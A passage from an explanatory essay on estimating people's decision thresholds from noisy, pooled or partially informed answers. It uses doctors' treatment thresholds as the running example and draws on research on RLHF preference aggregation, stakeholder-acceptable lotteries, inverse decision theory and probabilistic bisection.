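so a mean of 0.4 reads as 0.42 when r is 0.1. The error is much larger when the mean is far from one half. For example, a mean of 0.05 reads as 0.14, and more answers only make the wrong figure more precise. A questioner who knows r can subtract it from the share of noes and divide the result by 1 − 2r. Choosing x from a narrower range also helps. With questions between 0 and 10%, a mean of 3% reads as 3.4%, compared with 12.4% if x covers the full range.

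If the questioner doesn't know r, one answer per doctor can't reveal it. The two groups below give the same share of yeses at every x.

| | Group that makes errors | Group that makes none |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 0.1 | 0 |
| Doctors who treat everyone | 0% | 10% |
| Doctors with a threshold of 0.2 | 60% | 48% |
| Doctors with a threshold of 0.7 | 40% | 32% |
| Doctors who treat no one | 0% | 10% |
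| Yeses below 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Yeses from 20% to 70% | 58% | 58% |
| Yeses at 70% or above | 90% | 90% |
| Mean threshold | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Doctors who change their answer on a second asking | 0.18 of the group | none |

An estimate of 0.42 is wrong for the group that makes errors but right for the other. The questioner could tell the two groups apart by assuming that no doctor would treat a patient who certainly isn't having a heart attack. Every yes at x = 0 would then be an error, and the share of yeses there would be the flip rate. The questioner needs this assumption because the answers alone fit both groups.

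Asking each doctor the same question twice removes the need for that assumption. More answers can also show which doctors are in the same camp. With r = 0.1, the majority of three independent answers at x = 0.45 puts a doctor in the right camp 97% of the time. The questioner can then look for what explains the split, such as the hospital where each doctor works.

### Finding a mixture that everyone accepts

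Doctors who want different thresholds can't all have the one they prefer. Agreement is easier when people will accept anything that meets a minimum standard and the decision maker can mix several options, like the developer who picks a chatbot version at random for each conversation. *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (Choo, Goldberg and Teh, 2026) studies how to find a mixture that everyone accepts. Each person scores every option and accepts a mixture if its average score meets their minimum.

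In one example with three people and three options, no single option is acceptable to all three people, but they all accept a mixture of 25% option 1, 60% option 2 and 15% option 3.

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Minimum | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| Person 2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.725 |
| Person 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.32 |

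The questioner sees only whether each person accepts a proposed mixture, not these numbers. To learn one person's requirements, the questioner first asks about each option alone, then mixes an option the person accepts with one they reject and uses bisection search to find the proportion at which the answer changes. A few such points are enough to work out which mixtures the person accepts.

Learning everyone's requirements in this way would be expensive, so the method does it only when necessary:

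1. Propose a mixture and ask people whether they accept it.
2. If someone rejects it, learn that person's requirements in full.
3. Find a mixture that meets all the requirements learned so far, and propose it.
4. Stop when everyone accepts, or when no mixture meets the requirements learned so far.

If the search ends without a mixture, none exists, and the next step is to create a new option or make an existing one safer. When people greatly outnumber options, a randomized version of the method finds the full requirements of only a small fraction of people. But Choo and colleagues prove that the number of queries must still grow in proportion to the number of people, since anyone who isn't asked might object. The method also relies on exact answers, and a single flipped answer could end the search without a mixture even though an acceptable one exists.

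### When no mixture satisfies everyone

Teh and Goldberg give an example in which the requirements conflict. A cautious version of a chatbot gives a harmful reply to 0.1% of risky prompts but refuses 15% of harmless requests. For a permissive version, the figures are 0.9% and 3%. A safety team allows up to 0.5% harmful replies, a regulator allows up to 0.3%, and a customer allows up to 10% refusals.

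| Conversations sent to the cautious version | Harmful replies | Refusals | Who rejects the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.46% | 9.6% | regulator |
| 67% | 0.37% | 11% | regulator and customer |
| 75% | 0.30% | 12% | customer |
| 100% | 0.10% | 15% | customer |

The regulator requires at least 75% of conversations to go to the cautious version, and the customer accepts at most 58%, so no split satisfies both. The developer still has to choose, because keeping the current system is also one of the options.

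The developer could aim for a mixture that as few people as possible reject. By that standard, 75% and 100% are equally good, although the customer's limit is exceeded by two percentage points at 75% and by five at 100%. Teh and Goldberg therefore also consider how far a mixture is from being acceptable. If the developer minimizes the sum of the squared distances, two thirds of conversations go to the cautious version, halfway between what the regulator and the customer require. Both then reject the mixture, but neither by much. Minimizing the plain sum would not identify a single best mixture, because every mixture between 58% and 75% has the same total.

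Answers of "accept" or "reject" don't show how serious a violation is. The regulator's answers reveal the limit of 75%, but not whether falling five points short would be a minor problem or a disaster. Distance from the limit can be used instead, but this treats equal distances as equally serious for everyone. Sometimes the answers don't even determine the distance. Suppose there are three versions, and a regulator accepts only version A and rejects any mixture containing B or C. More questions won't show whether the regulator considers B much worse than C. Teh and Goldberg suggest planning for the largest violation consistent with the answers, and prove that no method can do better by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

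#### More people or more questions each

If the total number of queries is limited, the questioner can either ask more people or learn more about each one. Teh and Goldberg simulated 1,000 people in five groups with conflicting preferences over ten options. They allowed 3,200 queries in total and at most 109 per person, the number that exact learning requires.

| People asked | Queries per person | Violation above the minimum possible |
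|---|---|---|
| 5 | 109 | 0.038 |
| 80 | 40 | 0.006 |
| 320 | 10 | 0.037 |

With five people, the questioner learned each person's requirements exactly but learned little about the population as a whole. A sample of 320 was representative, but ten queries each were only enough to ask about each option on its own. The best way to divide queries among people depends on the population. In a variant where people's limits were less extreme, asking 320 people worked as well as asking 80.

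Teh and Goldberg (2026), in *Learning Lotteries with Minimal Stakeholder Violations from Membership Queries*, study how to minimize the number of people who reject a system. For safety requirements, they prefer counting rejections to adding up the sizes of violations, because a small total can hide many people who each find the system slightly below standard. If the developer chooses whom to ask at random, the number of people needed for a given accuracy doesn't depend on the size of the population, so a million customers require no larger a sample than a thousand customers do. In simulations with 500 people, mixtures based on a random sample of 120 averaged fewer than ten more rejections than the best possible mixture.

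A developer who always consults the same large customers has no such guarantee, even after asking them more questions. With three or more options, any procedure that chooses respondents without randomness may, in the worst case, satisfy none of the people it didn't ask, even if some mixture of the options would have satisfied them all.

### Pooling comparisons from many people

In the standard form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, chatbot developers ask many people to compare pairs of responses. They fit a single Bradley–Terry model to all the answers, as if one person had given them, and train the chatbot to produce responses that score highly. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that the model's scores rank responses by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory. A response's Borda count is its average share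 of wins when people compare it with each of the others.

Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B and B to C, while 40% prefer B to C and C to A.

| Response | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The model gives B the highest score, although a majority prefers A to each of the other responses. Without C, A would come first, but everyone prefers B to C, which raises B's average. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) discusses this as a known weakness that reward learning shares with the Borda count. The outcome isn't necessarily bad, since B is nobody's last choice and A is the last choice of 40%.

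People can also gain by answering dishonestly. If the 60% who favour A falsely claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40% and A would come first.

Pooling answers can also hide a minority's strong preferences. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a chatbot to advise students on college admissions. Most of its customers are from high-income families and slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, which is aid for low-income students. The low-income minority would benefit greatly from the information. If 80% of students each lose 1 unit from seeing it and 20% each gain 10, the average student gains 1.2 units. But 80% of the comparisons favor answers without it, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

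Siththaranjan and colleagues treat disagreement and noise as two forms of "hidden context", meaning anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the data. If hidden context affects all the options in the same way, the pooled scores still generally rank the options by average utility. If it affects some options more than others, the ranking can be wrong, and no method can always recover the right ranking from comparisons alone.

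"Distributional Preference Learning: Understanding and Accounting for Hidden Context in RLHF" suggests estimating a range of scores for each response instead of a single score. The paper tests this on data in which annotators judged some pairs of responses by helpfulness and others by harmlessness, without telling the model which criterion they used. Differences between responses explained 77–89% of the variation in scores when the model learned from one type of judgment, but only 53% when it learned from both. On prompts designed to get harmful replies from a chatbot, a standard model trained on both types of judgment preferred the harmful reply 25% of the time. Judging each reply by the low end of its range reduced this to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. A wide range shows that the answers conflict, but not whether people disagreed, used different criteria or made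 errors.

#### How much pooling can cost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the loss as a ratio, which they call distortion. It is the highest average utility that any choice of responses could achieve, divided by the average utility of what the method chooses. They assume that each person follows their own Bradley–Terry curve, with utilities between 0 and 1. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a ratio below

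(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

however many people take part. Here β again sets how reliably people choose the option they prefer. The limit is about 1.1 when β is 1 and about 2.5 when β is 5.

An example based on their proof shows where the loss comes from. Let β be 5, and suppose 11.2% of people value response A at 1 and every other response at 0. The remaining 88.8% value A at 0 and every other response at 0.05. People in the minority choose A 99.3% of the time, and those in the majority choose it 43.8% of the time. Overall, the group chooses A half the time, and it chooses each of the other responses half the time too. The data therefore do not distinguish A from the others, even though its average utility is 0.112, compared with 0.044 for each of the others.

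The minority's preference is 20 times as strong as the majority's, but it moves the chance of choosing A only eight times as far from one half. Random questions about thresholds avoid this problem because a doctor's chance of saying no is proportional to their threshold. Gölz and colleagues describe a similar case in which each person votes for an option with probability equal to its value to them, which makes the vote total an unbiased estimate of total utility.

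Several comparisons per person could reveal patterns that single comparisons can't. If each person in the example compares A with two other responses, and their errors are independent, 28% choose A both times, compared with 25% if they tossed coins. A method would have to look for such patterns within each person's answers, which standard reward learning does not do. Gölz and colleagues show that even with several comparisons per person, the same limit applies to any method that gives little weight to a response that loses to every other response by majority vote.

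Some methods come closer to the limit than others. The worst-case ratio for Nash learning from human feedback matches the limit exactly. This method chooses a mixture of responses that no other mixture would beat on average in direct comparisons. For standard reward learning with β = 5, the ratio can be higher than 2.5 but is at most 6.4. The upper bound of 6.4 applies only if training can change the chatbot's original behaviour without restriction. Developers normally restrict this change, and the worst-case ratio can then grow exponentially with β.

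### One rule or several

All these methods produce one result for the whole group. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) raises the question of whether the goal should be an average, a separate result for each subgroup or each user, or an aggregate that is robust to disagreement. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) points out that developers differ widely in how they handle annotators' judgments and often don't explain their choices.

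Some decisions need a single rule. If every doctor in the example followed their own threshold, a patient with a 30% risk would receive treatment on 60% of visits, depending on who was on duty. Under a common threshold, patients with the same risk would get the same treatment, even if 40% of the doctors disagreed with the threshold. Estimating a single rule also uses everyone's answers together instead of dividing them into smaller samples.

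The case against a single rule is strongest when people want different things and each person can be given a different response. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) give an example with two equally common types of user and two responses. Each type values a different response at 1 and the other at 0. Any fixed mixture of the responses has an average utility of 0.5, while a chatbot that knows each user's type can achieve 1.

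A method by Brodkey and colleagues learns what to offer users from one comparison per person, even when the groups overlap. For every group, it matches the best worst-case ratio that Gölz and colleagues proved for the population as a whole. Brodkey and colleagues tested it on comparisons simulated from people's ratings of four coffees. In the group that fared worst, the ratio was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning.

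The method has to know which groups a user belongs to, and it needs enough answers from each group. If a group makes up 1% of the population, estimates for that group need about 100 times as many respondents overall to be as accurate as estimates for the full population. If group membership is unrelated to users' preferences, the worst-case guarantee is no better than with a single rule. Separate thresholds could therefore make sense for the doctors if the two camps worked at hospitals with different equipment, but not if the only difference was who was on duty.

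## When the respondent uses only part of the evidence

A doctor can have one fixed threshold, make no random errors and still look inconsistent to a questioner who has more evidence than she uses. If she never looks at electrocardiograms, she will treat some patients whose full records show little danger and send home others who are at high risk. She applies the same threshold in every case, and a questioner can recover it by working out each patient's risk from only the features she considers.

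Inverse decision theory provides a framework for doing this. It takes the rule that people follow and works out which costs of different mistakes would make that rule the best one, reversing ordinary decision theory, which derives the best rule from the costs. Swartz, Cox and colleagues (2006), in *Inverse decision theory characterizing losses for a decision rule*, developed it for medicine, where probabilities are often easier to estimate than costs, especially when a decision affects both patients' health and a budget.

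A single established rule usually gives a range of relative costs. Suppose a protocol sorts patients into groups with risks of 5%, 15% and 40%, and treats only the last group. This is the best rule for any treatment threshold above 15% and up to 40%, and observing it for longer would not narrow that range. *Using Inverse Decision Theory to Determine a C/B Ratio*, an earlier conference abstract by Swartz, Cox and colleagues, accordingly presents the method as a way to put bounds on relative costs.

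The inference also depends on the rule being a good one. Davies, Cox and colleagues, in *Inverse decision theory with applications to screening and diagnosis*, describe two ways to use the method. An analyst can assume that the rule is optimal and infer the costs, or can work out which costs would make it optimal and judge whether they are reasonable. They applied the method to the standard of care for precancerous changes of the cervix and concluded that this standard is probably not optimal, in which case costs inferred by assuming it is would not reflect anyone's values.

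### How many decisions reveal a threshold

Laidlaw and Russell gave the first statistical analysis of the method. They begin with a doctor who uses all the evidence. The questioner sees a series of patients, knows the posterior probability q for each one, and notes whether the doctor treats. Any threshold that fits all the decisions can serve as the estimate.

The estimate can be too high by more than ε only if no patient had a risk between c and c + ε. The doctor would have treated such a patient, which would have ruled out every threshold above that patient's risk. Similarly, the estimate can be too low by more than ε only if no patient had a risk between c − ε and c.

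Let p_c be the density of cases near c, so that at least a share p_c·ε of patients fall within ε of c on each side. The chance that m patients all miss one of these two ranges is at most (1 − p_c·ε)^m, which is less than e^(−p_c·ε·m). Doubling this to cover both sides and requiring the result to be no more than δ gives

m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (p_c·ε).

If patients' risks are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, p_c is 1, and for ε = δ = 0.05 the formula requires 74 decisions. If only 1% of patients have risks within five points below c, and another 1% within five points above it, p_c is 0.2 and the number rises to 369. According to *Cooperative Inverse Decision Theory for Uncertain Preferences* (Robertson, Zhang and Koyejo, 2023), no method can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor.

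The formula also explains the earlier point that clear-cut cases give no information about c. If q is always 0 or 1, no patient falls near c, so p_c is zero and no number of decisions is enough.

Uncertain cases help only if some have risks near the threshold c. The outcome is most uncertain for a patient with a 50% risk, but decisions about a thousand such patients would show only whether c is above or below one half.

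### A doctor who ignores the electrocardiogram

Suppose a doctor with a threshold of 0.3 ignores the electrocardiogram (ECG). She treats a patient whose risk is 0.35 on the features she uses but 0.10 when the ECG is included. She does not treat another patient, whose risk is 0.25 on the features she uses but 0.60 when the ECG is included.

No single threshold c fits these decisions if we judge them by the full evidence. Treating at 0.10 implies that c is at most 0.10, while declining at 0.60 implies that it is above 0.60. But on the evidence she used, she treated at 0.35 and declined at 0.25, which is consistent with any threshold above 0.25 and no higher than 0.35.

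The pattern across many patients is just as misleading. The table shows 200 patients, 100 at each of the two risk levels she can distinguish.

| Risk without the ECG | Risk with the ECG | Patients | Her decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 10% | 50 | treat |
| 35% | 60% | 50 | treat |
| 25% | 10% | 70 | decline |
| 25% | 60% | 30 | decline |

She treats 42% (50 of 120) of the patients whose full risk is 10%, and 63% (50 of 80) of those whose full risk is 60%. She would make the same decision for every patient if she saw them again. However, a questioner who looked only at the full risk would think she leans the right way but is very erratic.

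Knowing her threshold is more useful than being able to predict her decisions. Suppose she counts a needless treatment as 3 units of harm and a missed heart attack as 7, which gives c = 0.3. Of the 100 patients she treats, 65 don't need it, and of the 100 she declines, 25 are having heart attacks. The total harm is 65 × 3 + 25 × 7 = 370. A decision aid that copied her would do the same harm. One that applied her threshold to the full evidence would treat the 80 patients with a 60% probability of a heart attack and decline the rest, which would reduce the harm by about half, to 32 × 3 + 12 × 7 = 180.

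#### The induced posterior

Laidlaw and Russell's analysis covers any respondent who picks the best rule from a restricted set, such as the rules that ignore a particular feature. They replace q with an induced posterior for each patient, which is the highest threshold at which a doctor limited to the same set of rules would still treat that patient. For doctors who ignore the ECG, the induced posterior is the risk calculated without the ECG, which is 0.35 for the first patient and 0.25 for the second.

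The definition works only if the rules are monotone, meaning that a doctor with a lower threshold treats every patient a doctor with a higher threshold would treat, and perhaps others. Doctors who ignore the same features satisfy this condition because they rank patients in the same order and differ only in their thresholds.

Under some other limitations, no single number can stand in for a patient's risk. Suppose a doctor has time for only one test. If she mainly fears missing a heart attack, she has a low threshold for treatment and picks a test that rarely misses one. If she mainly fears treating needlessly, she has a high threshold and picks a test that rarely gives a false alarm. A patient who is positive only on the second test would then be treated by the doctor with the high threshold but not by the doctor with the low one. No single risk could lead to both decisions, because any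 risk above the high threshold is also above the low one.

When the rules are monotone and the questioner knows which features the doctor ignores, the sample bound is still ln(2/δ)/(p_c·ε), but p_c now measures how many patients have a risk near c when risk is estimated from only the features she uses. The proof is the same with the induced posterior in place of q, because her decisions are perfectly ordered once the questioner ranks patients the way she does.

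This new p_c can be larger than the old one, so a doctor who ignores evidence can be easier to learn from. If the ECG settled every diagnosis, a doctor who read it would reveal nothing about her threshold. A doctor who ignored it would still face uncertain cases, and her decisions on them would help show where her threshold is. Laidlaw and Russell stress that this is counterintuitive, since less information would seem to make preferences harder to infer. But a doctor who ignored all the evidence would see the same average risk in every patient, so she would treat all of them or none, and her decisions would show only whether her threshold was above or below that average.

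### When the ignored features are unknown

The questioner usually doesn't know which features the doctor uses, but can list candidate sets of features. With five features that the doctor may or may not use, there are 2⁵ = 32 sets. For each set, the questioner calculates every patient's risk from those features alone and looks for a threshold that fits all the doctor's decisions.

A doctor's answers about two well-chosen patients can rule out some candidate feature sets. In the ECG example, no threshold fits her answers if we assume she uses all the evidence, but any threshold above 0.25 and up to 0.35 fits if we assume she ignores the ECG. A wrong feature set might also fit, however, and give a wrong threshold.

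In an appendix, Laidlaw and Russell give an example in which the same decisions fit a threshold of 2/5 under one assumption about how the respondent decides and 3/5 under another. The same can happen in an emergency department. Suppose there are two tests, A and B, and a doctor treats half of her patients. The table shows each half's risks according to each test alone.

| | Patients she declines | Patients she treats |
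|---|---|---|
| Risk on test A | 1% for half, 39% for half | 42% for a third, 99% for two thirds |
| Risk on test B | 1% for two thirds, 58% for a third | 61% for half, 99% for half |
| Share with a heart attack | 20% | 80% |

A doctor who uses only test A and has a threshold of 0.4 makes exactly these decisions, and so does a doctor who uses only test B and has a threshold of 0.6. The two doctors give the two kinds of mistake different relative weights, but we can't tell them apart by observing their decisions about ordinary patients, however many we observe.

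Laidlaw and Russell exclude such coincidences with a smoothness condition. For any two feature sets in the family, a small change in the threshold must only slightly change how closely a rule based on one set can match the best rule based on the other. The two tests violate this condition. At a threshold of 0.4, a rule based on test B perfectly matches the rule based on test A. At 0.38, the doctor who uses test A would also treat the patients at 39%, who make up a quarter of the total. Test B can't pick out those patients exactly, so even the best match becomes poor.

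If the condition holds, the decisions identify c even though nobody knows which features the doctor uses. However, the number of decisions guaranteed to be enough grows with 1/ε², instead of 1/ε when the questioner knows the features. Reducing the tolerance from five points to one therefore multiplies this number by 25 instead of 5. The number also increases with the variety of rules in the family.

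The extra factor arises because errors can be harder to detect when the questioner doesn't know which features the respondent uses. With known features, a threshold that is off by ε gives the wrong prediction for a share of patients proportional to ε. With unknown features, a wrong feature set can partly make up for a wrong threshold. Together, the two errors may affect predictions for a share of patients proportional only to ε², and the questioner has to wait for one of those patients to detect them. Robertson and colleagues describe this slower rate as tight too.

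The smoothness condition would be hard to verify in a real hospital, because it concerns the joint behaviour of every feature set in the family at every threshold. It is more practical to list every combination of features and threshold that fits the decisions so far. If these combinations include quite different thresholds, the data don't yet determine the threshold, even if the theorem guarantees an answer in the long run.

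### Why "nearly optimal" is too weak

Laidlaw and Russell prove that we can't identify c if we drop the assumption about features and assume only that the doctor's decisions are nearly as good as the best possible ones.

Suppose patients' risks are spread evenly from 0 to 100% and a doctor treats everyone at 30% or above. If her preferences imply a threshold of 30%, her decisions are perfect. If they imply 20% or 40%, her average loss per patient is 0.005 higher than under the best rule, on a scale where the losses from the two kinds of mistake add up to 1. A questioner who assumes that her average loss is within 0.005 of the lowest possible can't rule out any threshold from 20% to 40%, even after seeing a million decisions.

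The decisions of the doctor who ignores the ECG were worse than the best rule's by an average of 0.095 on the same scale over the 200 cases, 19 times as much. If the questioner knew only that figure, every threshold from 0.06 to 0.30 would be compatible with her decisions. If the questioner knows that she ignores the ECG, the compatible thresholds are instead those between 0.25 and 0.35.

Identifying a flawed respondent's preferences therefore depends much more on knowing the form of the flaw than on its size. The threshold can still be identified when the error is large, provided its structure is known. Even a tiny error that could take any form leaves an error floor that more data cannot remove. The error floor in comparisons of diagnostic programs has the same origin.

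### What the theorems assume

Laidlaw and Russell assume that the questioner knows the full distribution of features and outcomes, and so can calculate any patient's risk from any set of features. In a hospital, a statistical model would have to estimate those risks, and its errors would carry over to the threshold. If the model estimates a 20% risk for patients whose true risk, given the features the doctor uses, is 30%, the questioner will infer a threshold of 20% when the doctor's is 30%. In the ECG example the doctor ignored evidence, but she may also use evidence that is missing from the record, such as how ill the patient looks.

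The theorems also require the doctor to minimize her expected loss, given the features she uses. Even if she forgets about the ECG, she has to judge the risk correctly from blood pressure and heart rate. A doctor with a threshold of 0.3 who mistakes a 15% risk for 30% will treat that patient, and her decisions will look like those of a doctor who judges risk correctly and has a threshold of 0.15. The poor fit of the expected-cost model in Djulbegovic and colleagues' study counts against the assumption that doctors minimize expected loss.

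Finally, the model has no random errors. The questioner keeps only thresholds that agree with every decision, so one flipped answer can eliminate the true threshold or leave none. With a flip rate of 0.1, the chance that none of 74 decisions flips is about 0.04%. A natural repair is to choose the combination of features and threshold that contradicts the fewest decisions, but the theorems don't cover it. This repair also makes choosing features harder, since the questioner can no longer reject a feature set merely because a few decisions don't fit.

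### Choosing the cases

In all these results, the questioner only observes decisions. Most of the 74 patients in the first example don't help locate the threshold, because their risks are far from it. For an error-free doctor, the table compares observing decisions on evenly spread risks, with δ = 5%, to using a bisection search that picks each case.

| Accuracy ε | Decisions to observe | Cases to ask about |
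|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 74 | 4 |
| 0.01 | 369 | 6 |
| 0.001 | 3,689 | 9 |

Robertson and colleagues formalize this comparison. In their model, a doctor and a computer play a cooperative game, and both do better the closer the computer's final estimate is to the doctor's threshold. The computer picks cases from a collection, and the doctor classifies them. They prove that if every threshold is equally likely at the start, the pair can do no better than for the doctor to apply her threshold and the computer to use bisection. The error then shrinks geometrically with the number of decisions, n, whereas with passive observation it can shrink no faster than 1/n.

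If the doctor ignores the ECG, the saving depends on which risk the computer uses to pick the cases. Suppose it ranks patients by their full risk and starts with one whose risk is 60%, but 25% without the ECG. The doctor declines, and the search discards every threshold up to 60%, including hers. If the computer instead ranks patients by their risk without the ECG, the search works as well as it would with a doctor who used all the evidence. This follows directly from the induced posterior, although Laidlaw and Russell's theorems don't cover chosen cases.

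The questioner can also choose cases to find out what the doctor ignores. Take two patients who are identical except for their ECGs, which put one at 10% risk and the other at 60%. If the doctor treats only the second, she must be using the ECG. If she makes the same decision about both, she may be ignoring it, or her threshold may lie outside that range. For example, a doctor with a threshold of 5% would treat both patients even if she used the ECG. Further pairs at other risk levels can separate these explanations. In the example with tests A and B, the questioner would have to invent a patient for whom the two tests point in opposite directions, because no real patient has such results. There is no theorem yet on how many such questions a search over feature sets would need, but each question can eliminate several candidate sets at once, which ordinary patients rarely do.

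#### Treating ignored evidence as noise

Robertson and colleagues' method doesn't require the questioner to know or discover the ignored features. They assume only that the doctor becomes more likely to say yes as the full risk rises, and prove that any such respondent is equivalent to one whose threshold varies at random from case to case. The doctor in the table of 200 patients, for example, gives the same pattern of answers as someone whose threshold is at most 10% in 42% of cases, between 10% and 60% in 21%, and above 60% in the rest. A group of doctors who disagree could also give this pattern. The computer repeats each question with patients of similar risk until there is a clear majority for yes or no, and searches for the risk at which half the answers are yes.

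That point exists, but it need not be her threshold. Suppose that, judged without the ECG, 900 of the hospital's patients have a 25% risk and 100 have a 35% risk, and that the ECG splits each group in the same proportions as before. Of the 320 patients whose full risk is 60%, she now treats only 50, or 16%. A search for an even split would end above 60%, although her threshold is still 30%, because she now wrongly believes more patients to be at low risk.

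For respondents with missing information, Robertson and colleagues therefore also assume that the doctor adjusts her answers to steer the computer to the right threshold. They don't need this assumption for respondents who are rational, randomly noisy or members of a group. It is a strong assumption to make about a doctor who doesn't realize that she is overlooking something. Their simulations with missing features had encouraging results, but the study included no human respondents.

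### Stating the probability outright

The questioner can avoid the problem of features by stating the risk x in the question, as in the original bisection search. The respondent then has no ECG or blood pressure reading to overlook or misread. However, people may respond differently to a probability they read than to one they have learned from experience.

Psychologists call this difference the description–experience gap. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues compared people who read the odds of a gamble with people who learned them by drawing sample outcomes. Two of their problems involved losses and resemble a choice about treatment. Accepting the sure loss is like treating every patient and putting up with the side effects, while gambling is like leaving patients untreated.

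| Choice | Took the sure loss after reading the odds | Took the sure loss after sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of losing 32, or a sure loss of 3 | 64% | 28% |
| 80% chance of losing 4, or a sure loss of 3 | 28% | 56% |

People tend to act as if a rare event were more likely than it is when they read about it, and less likely than it is when they learn about it from experience. The rare event is a large loss in the first problem and a lucky escape in the second, so the gap between choices made from description and from experience reverses. If doctors behaved in the same way, they would be readier to treat when a question stated a low probability than when they saw a real patient with the same risk. The threshold inferred from their answers would then be lower than the one they use in practice, or higher if the treatment has a high threshold. Hertwig and Erev (2009), in *The description–experience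 gap in risky choice*, note that most of the evidence that people give rare events too much weight came from studies in which they read descriptions.

Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, combined studies in which more than 6,000 people made over 70,000 choices. The share of people choosing an option differed by an average of 9.7 percentage points between the two ways of learning the odds. The difference was about 20 points when people chose between a gamble and a sure outcome, but close to zero when both options were gambles. A second measure, based on the predictions of a standard model of risky choice, also showed a smaller difference for two gambles, but it was not close to zero.

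It is unclear which of these figures applies to a doctor. If treatment harms nearly everyone who receives it, the doctor's choice is like choosing between a gamble and a sure loss. In the cost model behind the threshold formula, however, treatment does harm only if the patient is healthy. Both options are then gambles, and the gap might be small.

Much of the gap comes from people seeing too few outcomes. In choices between a gamble and a sure outcome, the median participant drew only 14 samples from the two options together. With seven draws from the gamble, an event with a 10% chance fails to appear 48% of the time. Across all the studies that let people decide when to stop sampling, at least one possible outcome never appeared in 36% of trials. An experienced doctor has seen many more patients, which should reduce this part of the gap. But Wulff and colleagues found that a gap remained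 even when the samples closely matched the true odds. Their data also come entirely from small gambles for money, so we don't know how large the effect is in medicine.

In the only direct comparison of doctors' stated and observed thresholds, the threshold stated in the survey on blood clots was four times the one in the hospital records. If doctors gave a described risk more weight than an experienced one, the stated threshold should have been lower. The survey and the records also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show that this gap in weighting is absent in medicine. It does suggest that other differences between asking and observing can be large enough to hide the gap.

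A questioner can ask about both kinds of case and compare the results. For the doctor who ignores the ECG, stated probabilities would give a threshold near 0.3 if she responds to them as she does to patients. Real cases ranked by the risk calculated without the ECG would give the same threshold. If the two thresholds differ, she might weigh stated risks differently from those of real patients, misjudge risks from the features she uses, or ignore something else as well. The questioner can check whether she misjudges risks by asking her to estimate them for a few of the patients. If she gives about 25% and 35% for the patients with those calculated risks, misjudgment is not the cause.

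## When the assumed kind of error is the wrong one

Each method so far assumes something about how the respondent errs. If that assumption is wrong, the questioner may need only a few extra queries, or may get a badly wrong threshold no matter how many answers they collect.

### Wrong flip rates

Suppose a doctor with a sharp threshold c says no 30% of the time when she means yes, and says yes 10% of the time when she means no. A questioner who assumes a single flip rate of 20% has both rates wrong, but will still find the right threshold by searching for the point where the chance of a yes crosses one half. That chance is 10% for every patient below c and 70% for every patient at or above it, so it crosses one half exactly at c. The same holds for any two flip rates below one half. If the doctor said no 60% of the time when she meant yes, the chance of a yes would never rise above 40%, and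 the search would drift to the top of the range.

Misjudging how often the doctor errs overall matters more. The table shows the seven-step search among 100 locations when the true flip rate is 0.2 in both directions. The questioner ends each vote at the smallest lead that would keep the search's chance of failure below 5% if the assumed rate were correct.

| Assumed flip rate | Lead that ends a vote | Average queries | Failures the questioner expects | Actual failures |
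|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2 | 21 | 1.9% | 35% |
| 0.2 | 4 | 46 | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| 0.3 | 6 | 70 | 4.2% | 0.2% |

In the Bayesian search, a low assumed error rate also means that early errors take longer to correct. After a wrong no at 50%, a questioner who assumes a rate of 0.2 gives the lower half of the range a probability of 20%, and two correct answers bring it back above one half. With an assumed rate of 0.05, the probability drops to 5% and recovery takes four correct answers. With 0.01 it takes six, and with zero the method is ordinary bisection and never recovers.

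A questioner who is unsure of the flip rate, the probability that an answer is wrong, should overestimate it. Frazier, Henderson and Waeber (2016), in *Probabilistic Bisection Converges Almost as Quickly as Stochastic Approximation*, prove that the Bayesian search still converges to the threshold at a geometric rate if every answer is more reliable than the update assumes. *Thompson Sampling Guided Stochastic Searching on the Line for Deceptive Environments* (2017) presents a version of the search that doesn't need the flip rate as an input.

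If reliability also varies from query to query, no single guess at it is safe. In *Generalized Probabilistic Bisection for Stochastic Root-Finding*, Rodriguez and Ludkovski (2017) warn that the Bayesian search "might fail completely" when the questioner doesn't know how reliable each answer is. They repeat each query a fixed number of times and estimate its reliability from the size of the majority. This overstates reliability near the threshold, where answers are nearly random, because even coin tosses produce a majority. Ten tosses give an average majority of 62%, which implies an estimated flip rate of 0.38 instead of the true 0.5.

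Frazier and colleagues repeat each query until one answer has a convincing lead, using a test that assumes only that the chance of a wrong answer is below one half. To be right 95% of the time about which side of the queried point the threshold is on, the test needs at least ten answers, even if they all agree. Rodriguez and Ludkovski found that this approach performs poorly when queries are limited.

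### A one-sided error in a group

Unequal flip rates do real damage when each answer comes from a different doctor. Suppose the doctors' thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so the median is 0.5, and one in five "no" answers reaches the questioner as a "yes". Perhaps the form has "treat" ticked by default and some doctors forget to change it. At x, a share x of the doctors mean yes, and a fifth of the others appear to. The chance of a yes is

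x + 0.2·(1 − x) = 0.2 + 0.8x,

which equals one half at x = 0.375. A noisy search for the median, like the one by Gretta and Price, therefore settles there. More answers make the questioner surer of the wrong value. The table assumes the best case, in which every query is close to the crossing and the questioner knows the slope of the curve.

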